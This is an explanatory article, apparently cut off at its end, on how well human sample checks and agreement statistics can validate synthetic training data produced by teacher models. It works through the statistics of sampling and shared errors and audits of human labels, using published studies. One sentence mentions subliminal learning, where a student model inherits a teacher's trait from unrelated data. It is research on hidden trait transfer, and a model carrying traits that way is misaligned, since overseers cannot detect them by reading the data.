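# Limits of human evaluation for validating synthetic training data

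## How teacher models make training data and how people check it

Synthetic training data is the output of one AI model, the teacher, that developers use to train another, the student. It may consist of questions, answers, labels or whole documents. The student can learn the teacher's mistakes, so developers often ask people to read a small random sample of the data and then apply the result to the whole dataset. How much this check can establish depends on what question the reviewers answer and where the faults are in the data.

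### Why developers train on model-written data

The companies that built the first chatbots paid people to write good answers and to pick the better of two replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, Nathan Lambert dates the shift away from this practice to GPT-4-class models, the first that could write and grade text reliably enough to feed a training pipeline. Price also drove much of the shift. In *Lecture 7* of a course on the same material, Lambert puts one human preference judgement at $1 to $10 or more and a model's at less than one cent. The supply of human text is another factor. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Yao Yi'an (2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that good public human text will nearly run out between 2026 and 2032.

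According to Lambert, the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and benchmarks still need people to establish the right answers. For ordinary written answers, though, teacher models now do better than most human writers can at scale. Reviewers are therefore in the odd position of checking a kind of writing that developers stopped buying from people partly because the models did it better.

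People also cannot check much of the data. Stanford Alpaca, a dataset from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Both datasets are for fine-tuning, the later and smaller part of training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, in which a model learns from general text. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 200,000 years to read them.

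*It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Leading commercial models also use synthetic data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the training mix included data generated by other models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says some of the synthetic data came from in-house models that are not on the market, so outsiders have no ordinary way to examine those teacher models.

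### One pipeline, from prompt to student

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their pipeline from start to finish in *HumanLLM*. They wanted a model that could predict what a particular person would do, think or write. They started with public posts, blogs and product reviews, and kept about 5.5 million texts.

The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. For each user, the researchers gave it all the texts they had from that person, in date order, and asked for a profile. They also asked it to turn single texts into a short scenario, a question about what the person did or felt, and the answer.

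Despite strict prompts, some scenarios gave away the answer to their own question, and some profiles described experiences that the user had never had. There was far too much text for people to check, so a second model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, scored every item from 1 to 10 on points such as invention, coverage and leaked answers. Lei and colleagues kept an item only if its overall score exceeded 8 and every other score exceeded 7. This filter removed about 30% of the user profiles, 60% of the scenarios and 40% of the questions. Other pipelines also use software to delete near-duplicates, reject badly formatted text and discard text to which a reference model assigns a very low probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these steps as typical.

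After the filtering step, three graduate students rated 120 of the 1,195,717 instances in the training set, or about one in ten thousand. The set combined text from the teacher model with text from users, and the researchers used it to fine-tune five small open models as student models.

The score of one student, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 6.7% to 27.4% on the project's own multiple-choice tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this extrinsic evaluation, which measures the data's effect on a task, whereas reading the data is intrinsic evaluation. But an extrinsic test can share the teacher's faults. In three of the five tasks, the right options came from the teacher's extractions and the wrong ones from other models, so a student could score higher by learning the teacher's style as well as by learning about people.

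### What a human baseline can mean

Papers often report that synthetic data did well against a human baseline, and the phrase covers three quite different comparisons.

In the simplest kind of check, people rate whether generated items are acceptable, as the graduate students did for HumanLLM. They don't compare the items with human-made ones, so a high rating doesn't show whether a person would have written something better.

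In another kind of check, people label the same items as the teacher, and researchers count the matches. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon in *SynthAVE*. Their data were meant for testing models rather than training them, but the same procedure works for training labels. Their teacher produced 12,726 product texts, each with a label stating whether a claimed attribute, such as a colour, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the text. Seven models, with three prompts each, voted on every label. An expert decided the 1,416 cases in which the vote contradicted the teacher. The researchers accepted the remaining labels unread, then had an expert audit 400 of them, and the expert overturned 12.

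The teacher's labels are 92.6% accurate if every unread label counts as correct, and 90.5% accurate after an adjustment based on the audit. No person looked at 10,910 of the items. The method also counts every disagreement between expert and teacher as the teacher's error, although people mislabel items too.

The remaining comparison tests whether a student model can learn as much from a whole generated dataset as from a human-written one. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) applies it to social media comments written by people, by a single model and by several models. The paper trains the same small classifier on each collection and tests every version on the same set of human comments. The classifiers trained on synthetic comments did about as well as the one trained on human comments, and often better on the rarer classes. This method is attractive because nobody has to judge individual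 comments, but for the same reason it can miss bad comments that don't hurt the classifier's performance.

### Measuring whether reviewers agree

When people judge the data, researchers usually have two or more of them judge some of the same items and report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often they reach the same verdict. The raw percentage of agreement overstates how reliable the reviewers are when most items are sound, because two people who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree.

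Suppose two reviewers each read 100 items, and each passes 90 and flags 10. They both pass 83 of the items and both flag 3, so they agree on 86%. If each had handed out those 90 passes and 10 flags at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22$$

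Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low kappa is fair because the reviewers agreed on only 3 of the 17 items that at least one of them flagged. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it compares observed with expected disagreement. It handles more than two reviewers and missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

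Both statistics measure consistency, and reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Scarinci and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 between the models' vote and "expert" labels, but those labels include thousands that they had accepted because the vote matched the teacher. They acknowledge that the figure is not fully independent. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers 10,000 generated course reviews and uses a model to audit whether each label fits its text. Its kappa of 0.56 measures how well that auditor matches human labels on two other collections, so it is only indirect evidence about the synthetic reviews.

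### Two checks from 2026

Two of the three graduate students, none of whom was an author of the paper, scored each of the 120 instances in HumanLLM. They gave each instance a single score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant no invented content and high plausibility. The mean score was 4.65, and agreement between the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65. Lei and colleagues concluded that their data had "high reliability and strong fidelity to the original human behaviors".

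An average of 4.65 over 240 ratings does not show how common serious invention was. If 84 of the ratings were 4 and the rest 5, the dataset would be fine. But the average would be the same if 21 were 1 and the rest 5, and then nearly a tenth of the ratings would indicate serious invention. The scale also did not cover leaked answers, a fault the researchers had noticed and left to the filter.

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model to spot wrong translations of mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The work started with 17,825 correct pairs of an English statement and its Lean version. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4, altered the Lean versions, introducing one of 28 types of error each time and recording the type. Of the altered versions, 56,673 compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as valid code. The same model then classified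 each error again, and 52,521 passed this label check. Because one model both made and checked the labels, the check offers little protection against mistakes the model tends to repeat.

For the human check, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 instances proportionally across the 28 types and found that 196 (98%) had the correct label. Most of the errors were confusions between neighbouring types. They concluded that the pipeline yields "high-quality annotations with minimal noise", but noted that they had checked only a small subset. A rate based on 200 items has a margin of error, but the check addressed most of what they concluded, which was about labels.

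The same paper also reports 960 judgements by Lean experts on separate steps of the work. They judged the teacher successful at introducing errors in 78.3% of cases and at relabelling in 86.2%. These lower figures don't contradict the 98%, because a relabelled item needed a suitable location, explanation and correction, as well as the right type, to count as right. But a reader who saw only the spot check would think better of the teacher than one who saw the experts' verdicts.

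The experts' agreement scores also depend heavily on the level of agreement expected by chance. Two experts both judged 38 of the introduced errors and agreed on 32, or 84.2%, for which the paper reports a kappa of 0.684. That value follows if chance agreement is 50%. If both experts had passed 78% of those items, the rate in the full set, chance agreement would have been 66% and kappa about 0.54.

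### Four kinds of fault

Whether a reviewer can find a fault depends mainly on where it is visible. Any attentive reader can see a *plain item error* in a single example. These errors include a wrong sum, a label that contradicts its text, and a scenario that contains the answer to its own question. Spot checks work well for them.

A *hard item error* is also contained in one example, but finding it takes an expert or a great deal of work. Invented experiences in a HumanLLM profile can be hard item errors, because the profile summarises everything the researchers had from one user, and a reviewer would have to read all of it to be sure that an event never happened. A clearer example comes from Lean, which evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 over the natural numbers. A statement that relies on ordinary subtraction can therefore look right and compile but mean something else. Wang and colleagues call such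 errors "easy to overlook".

A *set-level fault* is a problem with the dataset as a whole that cannot be seen in any single item. For example, a thousand generated comments may each be natural and sensible but all express the same opinion. A dataset may also lack whole topics, or its items may all be too easy. Reading the items carefully does not help much in finding these faults. If a dataset of a million items were really 100,000 items in ten near-identical versions each, a random sample of 120 would contain two versions of the same item only about 6% of the time, so reviewers would most likely report no problem. Software that compares every item with every other would find the copies, and a comparison of whole datasets might detect their effect.

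A *training-only fault* shows up only after a student model has learned from the data. Wang and colleagues found one when they trained a student on errors made by mechanical rules, such as changing a constant or negating an equation, instead of errors made by the teacher. This student caught about 5% of the wrong translations in their test, while the student trained on the teacher's errors caught 84%. They attribute the failure to the first student relying on surface signs of mechanical editing and passing nearly everything else. The test errors came from the teacher's method, which favoured the second student, but hardly by enough to explain such a large gap.

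*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that models trained partly on synthetic reviews of scientific papers gave more of their recommendations within a narrow band of ratings than a model whose last round of training included no such reviews. It is also hard to judge by reading which model will make a good teacher. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, observes that leading open projects have struggled to make the strongest models work as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

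The extreme case is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait. To study this, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) fine-tunes teachers on documents about a single favoured animal, such as the bear.

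## What a sample check and an agreement score can prove

Reading the data can't reveal a trait that a student model inherits from its teacher, so a spot check can at most estimate how many items contain a fault that a reader could see. That estimate can be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative, and checking more items makes this less likely. It can also be wrong because reviewers miss faults or make the same mistakes as the teacher, and a larger sample doesn't fix either problem.

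### The luck of the draw

Suppose for now that reviewers never err, and that they find 4 faults in 200 randomly chosen items, as in the FormalRx spot check. The fault rate in the sample is 2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. Researchers who calculated such an interval for every sample they drew would capture the true rate about 95 times in 100. In a dataset of 50,000 items, this one leaves room for anything between 400 faulty items and 2,500. (These figures come from Wilson's score formula. The more familiar formula, the rate plus or minus about two standard errors, gives 0.1% to 3.9%, and its upper end is too low when faults are this rare.)

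The width of the interval depends on how many items people read and barely on the size of the dataset. Reading two hundred items gives about as precise an estimate for ten billion rows as for ten thousand, so the tiny share of HumanLLM's data that its reviewers read was not a flaw in itself. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many items.

*IncompeBench* (2026), a test collection for music search, uses the standard formula for choosing a sample size:

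$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Here $p$ is the rate the researchers expect, $e$ is the margin of error they will accept, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They arrived at 385 items, the result for a rate of 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish labels that are 60% correct from labels that are 75% correct. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to know whether 1% or 3% of the training data is wrong. By the same formula, estimating a fault rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 items.

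A random sample with no faults only puts an upper bound on the dataset's fault rate. If a share $f$ of the dataset is faulty, the chance that $n$ random items are all sound is $(1-f)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $f$ gives an upper bound of roughly $3/n$. A clean sample of 200 is therefore compatible with a fault rate of up to 1.5%, and reviewers would need about 3,000 clean items to lower the bound to 0.1%.

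A sample check will usually miss a rare fault. If one row in every thousand has a certain fault, the chance that a sample of 200 contains even one such row is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. In a dataset of a million rows, reviewers would then have about an 82% chance of seeing none of the thousand faulty ones. A thousand scattered typing errors would probably not harm a student model, but a thousand rows that repeat the same false claim might.

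These calculations all assume that the items were chosen at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what the labels prove without that assumption. If people read 200 of 10,000 items and find 4 faulty, the dataset contains between 4 and 9,804 faulty items, because nothing is known about the other 9,800, and only random selection narrows that range.

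*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) shows how a convenient sample can mislead. The researchers used a model to judge whether messages mistreated a chatbot, and people checked its labels on the first rows of each file. In one file, five of the seven true cases of mistreatment fell within the first 22 rows, which would happen by chance about once in 200 times. The checkers and the model agreed on every label in those rows, but the researchers concede that a representative sample might have shown a different level of agreement.

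### Reviewers who miss faults and flag sound items

Real reviewers pass some faulty items and flag some sound ones. Let $f$ be the true fault rate, $Se$ the reviewer's sensitivity (the share of faulty items flagged) and $Sp$ the specificity (the share of sound items passed). The share of items the reviewer flags is then

$$r = Se \cdot f + (1 - Sp)(1 - f)$$

The flag rate includes both real faults that the reviewer caught and false alarms. If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% reads 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, they flag 60 faulty items and 18 sound ones, for a flag rate of 7.8%. If only 20 are faulty, they flag 12 faulty items and about 20 sound ones, for a rate of 3.2%. The flag rate therefore understates the true fault rate of 10% in the first case and overstates the true rate of 2% in the second.

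Solving for $f$ turns the flag rate back into a fault rate:

$$f = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the first case this gives (0.078 − 0.02) / 0.58, which equals the true rate of 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to models that grade other models, and Choi and colleagues extend it to human reviewers.

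The correction also magnifies uncertainty, since dividing by 0.58 multiplies the sampling error by about 1.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the reviewer flags sound items almost as often as faulty ones. If a reviewer flags 30% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point change in the reviewer's overall flag rate moves the corrected estimate by ten points.

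False alarms limit how low a fault rate the method can detect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find pairs of peer-review comments that made similar points, and tested it on pairs with known answers. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. Whenever it reported a rate below 3.2%, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers recorded as zero. A human reviewer with the same specificity would flag about six items in a sample of 200 sound ones, so four flags would be no evidence of any fault.

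The correction can also fail when a checker misses faults. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model-based checker flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the formula returns zero or less whatever the checker's sensitivity, because it can only scale up flagged faults.

The formula requires $Se$ and $Sp$, which researchers can measure only on items whose true status they have established in some other way. A flag rate of 2% is consistent with a fault rate of 2% if the reviewer is perfect, 4% if the reviewer catches half the faults and raises no false alarms, or zero if the reviewer's specificity is 98%. Choi and colleagues conclude that when the reviewers' reliability is unknown, one human label per item generally cannot determine a dataset's accuracy. Even when researchers estimate that reliability from a calibration set,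 the uncertainty in the estimate remains in the result no matter how many more items people review.

The measured rates must also hold for the faults in this dataset. Researchers who measure a reviewer's error rate on ordinary items and then apply it to a teacher's output are assuming that the reviewer does no worse on the items the teacher got wrong. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, whether the reviewer errs has nothing to do with whether the teacher errs. The true answer must be fixed because two competent judges will agree most of the time by both being right, and the assumption concerns only their mistakes.

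The assumption could fail because an ambiguous question, a popular misconception or misleading wording can lead both a person and a model to the wrong answer.

### Mistakes that the teacher and the reviewer share

Consider a task with yes/no labels, in which the teacher is wrong on a share $p$ of the items and a human labeller is wrong on a share $q$. Score each of them 1 on an item they get wrong and 0 on an item they get right. The teacher's score then has variance $p(1-p)$ and the human's has variance $q(1-q)$. The correlation between the two scores is, by definition,

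$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

and rearranging it gives

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

The term $pq$ is the overlap that two independent judges would have by chance, and the rest comes from shared weaknesses. Both judges cannot be wrong more often than the better one is, so the upper limit is $\min(p, q)$. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use these relations to study false agreement, in which two models both accept the same false claim. They point out that independent judges with error rates of 10% and 5% would share errors on 0.5% of the items, but the overlap could be as high as 5%. Even when each judge's accuracy is known, the rate of shared errors could therefore be up to ten times what chance would produce.

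Now suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of the items and the human on 15%. The table shows the results for 1,000 items at three levels of correlation between their errors, the last being the highest these error rates allow.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ ≈ 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 808 | 850 |
| Only the teacher wrong | 85 | 42 | 0 |
| Only the human wrong | 135 | 92 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 58 | 100 |
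| Agreement | 78% | 87% | 95% |

The teacher makes 100 mistakes and the human 150 in every column. Between the first column and the second, agreement rises by nearly nine points while the hidden errors almost quadruple. Agreement rises because two disagreements disappear each time a teacher's mistake and a human's mistake fall on the same item instead of on two different ones. Correcting for chance does not help. If yes and no are equally common and neither judge favours one of them, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.56 to 0.73 to 0.90 across the three columns, and 0.90 would usually be considered strong agreement.

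The example also shows that shared errors can make the correction for imperfect reviewers underestimate the teacher's error rate. With independent errors, the human contradicts 85 of the teacher's 100 mistakes, a sensitivity of 85%. At a correlation of 0.4, the human contradicts only 42. A researcher who knows that the human is right 85% of the time and assumes independence would enter 85% for both sensitivity and specificity. At that correlation, the human disagrees with the teacher on 13.4% of the items, so the formula gives (0.134 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about −2%. The researcher would conclude that the teacher makes no mistakes, although its error rate is 10%.

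A correlation of 0.4 is within the range that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models, where averages ran from about 0.25 to 0.42 depending on the pairing and the method. The correlation between a person and a model may be higher or lower. Yes/no labels are also the worst case, because two judges who are both wrong must give the same answer. When there are many possible answers, they can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement shows that there is a problem.

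### Why it is not enough to review the disagreements

One way to save expert time is to have two judges label every item and send an expert only those on which they disagree. Scarinci and colleagues started this way with SynthAVE, then audited 400 of the labels that nobody had read.

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, uses two models as judges and a human arbiter to settle their disagreements. The arbiter saw the source material and both labels, in random order and without the models' names, which guards against favouritism. GPT-5-mini was right in about 49% of the disagreements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 41%. In roughly one case in ten, neither was right and the arbiter supplied another label, which suggests that the two models sometimes go wrong on the same item. When their wrong labels match, the item never reaches the arbiter.

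In the example with a correlation of 0.4, a perfect expert would receive 134 of the 1,000 items, fix 42 of the teacher's mistakes and leave 58 in the data. If the researchers then assumed that every label the judges had agreed on was correct, they would estimate the teacher's accuracy at 95.8%, when it is 90%. At the highest possible correlation, the expert would side with the teacher in all 50 disputes, so the researchers would estimate its accuracy at 100% with 100 wrong labels still in the dataset.

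Medical laboratories faced this problem long ago, when they began comparing new diagnostic tests with older, imperfect ones. They ran a third test on the samples where the two disagreed, a practice called discrepant resolution. In its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using the results to estimate accuracy and explains why with a hypothetical study of 220 people. The new and old tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A reference test, assumed to be always right, is then run on the other nine and supports the new test in eight cases and the old test in one. If the laboratory replaces the old test's results with the reference results for those nine people, apparent agreement rises to 99.5%.

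But the reference test also gives the true status of the 211 people on whom the tests agreed, and both tests were wrong about seven of them. They missed the disease in six people and gave one healthy person a positive result. The new test detects 44 of the 51 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 86%. Calculated from the amended table, it would be 45 of 46, or 98%. The old test shares seven of the new test's eight errors. If each test made as many errors as it does now, but independently, they would share about 0.5 errors on average. The correlation between their errors is 0.62.

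Apparent agreement cannot fall under this procedure, because results can only move from the disagreement cells to the agreement cells. The FDA notes that settling the disputes by tossing a coin would also raise apparent agreement. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disputed cases alone, even with a perfect arbiter, and says researchers must also resolve at least some of the cases on which the tests agree.

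Some researchers at least heed the warning against changing the table. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test on 86 discordant results agreed with the new system in 55 of them. The researchers reported this count but did not reclassify any results, because a third imperfect test, run only on the disputed samples, could not establish which result was right.

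### Inferring accuracy from agreement

A more ambitious approach estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the true labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against that guess. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to judges who appear more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

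The simplest version shows why this can work. Say that judges $i$ and $j$ label yes/no items, err independently at rates $e_i$ and $e_j$, and err as often on one answer as on the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $a_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j)$$

Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown error rates. If every pair agrees on 82% of the items, the solution is that each judge errs on 10%. (The equations cannot tell judges who are right 90% of the time from judges who are wrong 90% of the time, so the method also has to assume that they do better than chance.)

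These calculations assume that the judges' errors are conditionally independent. If the same three judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, each pair agrees on 89.2% of the items, and the equations return an error rate of 5.7%, a little over half the true rate. If the three always made the same mistakes, they would always agree, and the inferred error rate would be zero.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested a method of this family on real judgements. They asked seven open models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, and collected ten judgements from each model on every item. They varied the prompt and used an easier and a harder set of questions, for 42 combinations in all, and had human labels for comparison. On the easier set, ten judgements carried as much information as one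 or two independent ones. The standard method underestimated the judges' total error in all 42 combinations, and none of its 95% intervals for how often a judge accepted a wrong answer contained the value based on the human labels.

Ten answers from one model are an extreme case of shared error. A panel of different judges should do better, but it still may not do well. Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate a ceiling on how often two models accept the same false claim. On claims about film reviews, the true rate exceeded the estimated ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs of models. On a dataset of simple facts, this happened for only 9 of 105 pairs, but nobody could tell which case applied without labels.

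Zhang and Martinez also built a version that estimates the correlation along with the other quantities. On the easier set, its intervals contained the human-based value about 90% of the time, mainly because they were about twelve times wider. In simulations with correlations of 0.75 and above, it still substantially underestimated the error. Allowing for shared mistakes makes the estimate reflect its uncertainty better, but it doesn't provide the missing information.

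Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look like correct agreement. In the paper's illustration, two judges share 10 errors in 100 pairs of claims, and contradictions reveal 6 of them. The other 4 can't be distinguished from correct agreement using the answers alone, because the same answers would be correct if the other claim in each pair were true.

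### Verifying a random sample of everything

Evaluators can detect shared errors by establishing the correct answers for a random sample that includes items on which everyone agreed. If the verified answers are right, the fault rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the fault rate in the dataset, however correlated the teacher's and reviewer's errors are. In the example with a 10% error rate, verifying 400 random items would give an interval of roughly 7% to 13%. Verifying only agreed items can also help show whether errors are correlated. Among 300 of them, about 6 would be wrong if the errors were independent and about 20 if the correlation were 0.4.

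Choi and colleagues tested how well checking a sample of answers recovers a known accuracy rate. They used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.54% of which were correct, and simulated 5,000 audits of each sampling design. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, drew a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. With 200 verified answers, the estimates showed almost no bias and a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points. The model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, but this did not harm the estimates because the researchers used it only to form the groups. Taking the same number of answers from every group raised the typical error to about 4.6 points, because many of the checks went to groups that held few answers.

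A developer can also combine a small verified sample with a cheap reviewer who labels everything. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* considers a method called PPI++, which amounts to

$$\hat{f} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{r} - \hat{r}_{s})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the verified fault rate in the sample, $\hat{r}$ is the cheap reviewer's flag rate over the whole dataset, and $\hat{r}_{s}$ is the same reviewer's flag rate within the sample. Suppose 11% of the sample is faulty, and the reviewer flags 7% of the sample but 8% of the dataset. The sample then seems to contain slightly too few suspicious items, so the method raises the estimate, by one percentage point to 12% if $\lambda$ is 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the method ignores the reviewer. Because the sample is random, the two flag rates are equal on average, so even a reviewer who shares all the teacher's blind spots can't bias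 the result much, though such a reviewer does little to improve it. Each new dataset needs its own verified sample, however, whereas a developer could reuse the reviewer's measured sensitivity and specificity if these stayed the same from one teacher to the next.

Model judges save less human labeling than one might expect. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to audit a model's answers directly with the number needed to calibrate a second model as the judge. Calibration needed fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on the text questions and in none on a set of questions with images. Most of the judges had high overall accuracy, but several accepted too many wrong answers.

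The sample size needed depends on the purpose. When a judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, Zhang and Martinez found that labelling 5% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 percentage points to 3. This overstates the improvement, because they picked the labelled items so that right and wrong answers appeared in their true proportions. The labels also didn't identify which of the remaining items were wrong. A developer can learn from a verified sample that 10% of a dataset is faulty, but nearly all the faulty items may still be in it.

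*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. Models labelled the tasks for inconsistent materials in two rounds, and experts settled the 107 cases where the rounds disagreed. Reviewers then examined 90 of the 1,400 agreed cases without seeing the models' labels or reports, and found two wrong labels. The researchers had oversampled the suspicious categories, and both errors were among the 25 tasks reviewed from a group of 149. Weighting by group size gives an estimated error rate of 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400.

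The paper rightly does not treat 0.85% as an upper bound. The other 65 items contained no errors. But even if they were a single random sample, the $3/n$ rule would allow an error rate of 4.6% among the 1,251 tasks they represent, or nearly 60 more wrong labels.

A sample check tests the labels two models agree on by measuring how often reviewers, working from the evidence, find those labels wrong. How often the reviewers agree with each other is a different measure. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound, two people reviewed 200 random items on which two models had agreed. The reviewers agreed with each other more than 95% of the time about where the errors were, and the paper takes this as a sign that agreement between the models is reliable. But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, just as two models can.

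A second opinion that depends on the first does not verify it. In *HOLogicBench* (2026), a reviewer who could see a model's notes on 64 attempts at logic problems confirmed the model's main verdict on 54 of them. The paper states that this measures agreement, not accuracy, and that a sample chosen to contain many errors cannot show how common errors are. Running a program, checking a proof by computer or reading everything a HumanLLM user had posted would come closer to independent evidence.

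For many kinds of data no such evidence exists, and the labels treated as truth are themselves human judgements. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, notes that most correction methods assume people label a random subset without error. In the study used as the paper's main example, trained coders judged the tone of passages from US congressional speeches about immigration and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.5. In simulations with imperfect human labels, the usual correction methods gave substantially biased estimates and unreliable intervals.

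Nakamura's method tolerates human mistakes if several people label the same items and their mistakes are unrelated to the true label and to the content of the text. It therefore offers no protection when a misleading passage fools most readers.

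## Audits of the human labels used as the standard

Comparisons between a teacher and a human baseline usually treat the human labels as correct. Several research groups have checked the quality of such labels. Most of these labels came from test sets or evaluations of model output, not from checks on synthetic training data. But the work is much the same, since in each case a person reads an item, follows written instructions and picks a category.

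A human label can be questionable for three reasons. The labeller may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a detail. The item may be ambiguous, so that careful people can reasonably choose different labels. Or the instructions may be vague or contradictory. A second reader can catch a mistake, but can't make an ambiguous item clear or fix flawed instructions.

### Errors that survive a second check

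Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, tested DataRubrics, a scheme for recording how a dataset was made, including whether people or models wrote and labelled it. Experts applied it to 100 papers from the AI conference NeurIPS. One expert annotated each paper, and another checked and corrected the annotations. The researchers then re-examined 100 of the finished annotations, using outputs from GPT-4.1 mini to help, and concluded that 26 were still wrong. If those 100 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 18% to 35%. Human labels with that many errors could not confirm that a teacher's labels are 98% correct.

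Winata and colleagues report that the expert annotators often overlooked fine details. In many of the errors, they had recorded human-written annotations as model-generated. GPT-4.1 mini made similar mistakes when it applied the scheme by itself, so some papers were probably just unclear about who had done the labelling.

Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, reviewed only human labels that differed from a model's. They used the UKP corpus, which contains more than 25,000 sentences from online comments on controversial topics. Seven crowdworkers had independently labelled each sentence as an argument for a position, an argument against it or no argument. The researchers gave two models 200 of these sentences, all about the minimum wage, and reviewed the 46 for which at least one model's label differed from the human label.

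| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the human label | 31 | 35 |
| Human label wrong, model right | 13 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Model wrong, human label right | 17 | 21 |

The models were wrong in most of the disputes, but the human label was wrong in 14 of them for each model. Counting GPT-4o as correct in the disputes where it was right would raise its accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues call the higher figure premature because they had not checked any label on which the models and the annotators agreed. They suspect that errors among those labels are very rare, but if 5% of the 169 labels that GPT-4o shared with the annotators were wrong, its accuracy would fall to about 87%.

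People can also miss an error altogether, and reviewing the annotations they made won't reveal it. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers and models mark the exact words that contained an error and categorize each error. The texts were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. The crowdworkers had all passed a qualification test. The models also marked propaganda techniques in news articles that experts had already annotated.

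Seven of the researchers judged 216 of the models' annotations across the two tasks and found 49.5% correct. Measured in characters, 24% of the text in these correct annotations also had a human annotation in the same category, and 51% had one in any category. Roughly half of the text that the models had correctly marked therefore had no human annotation.

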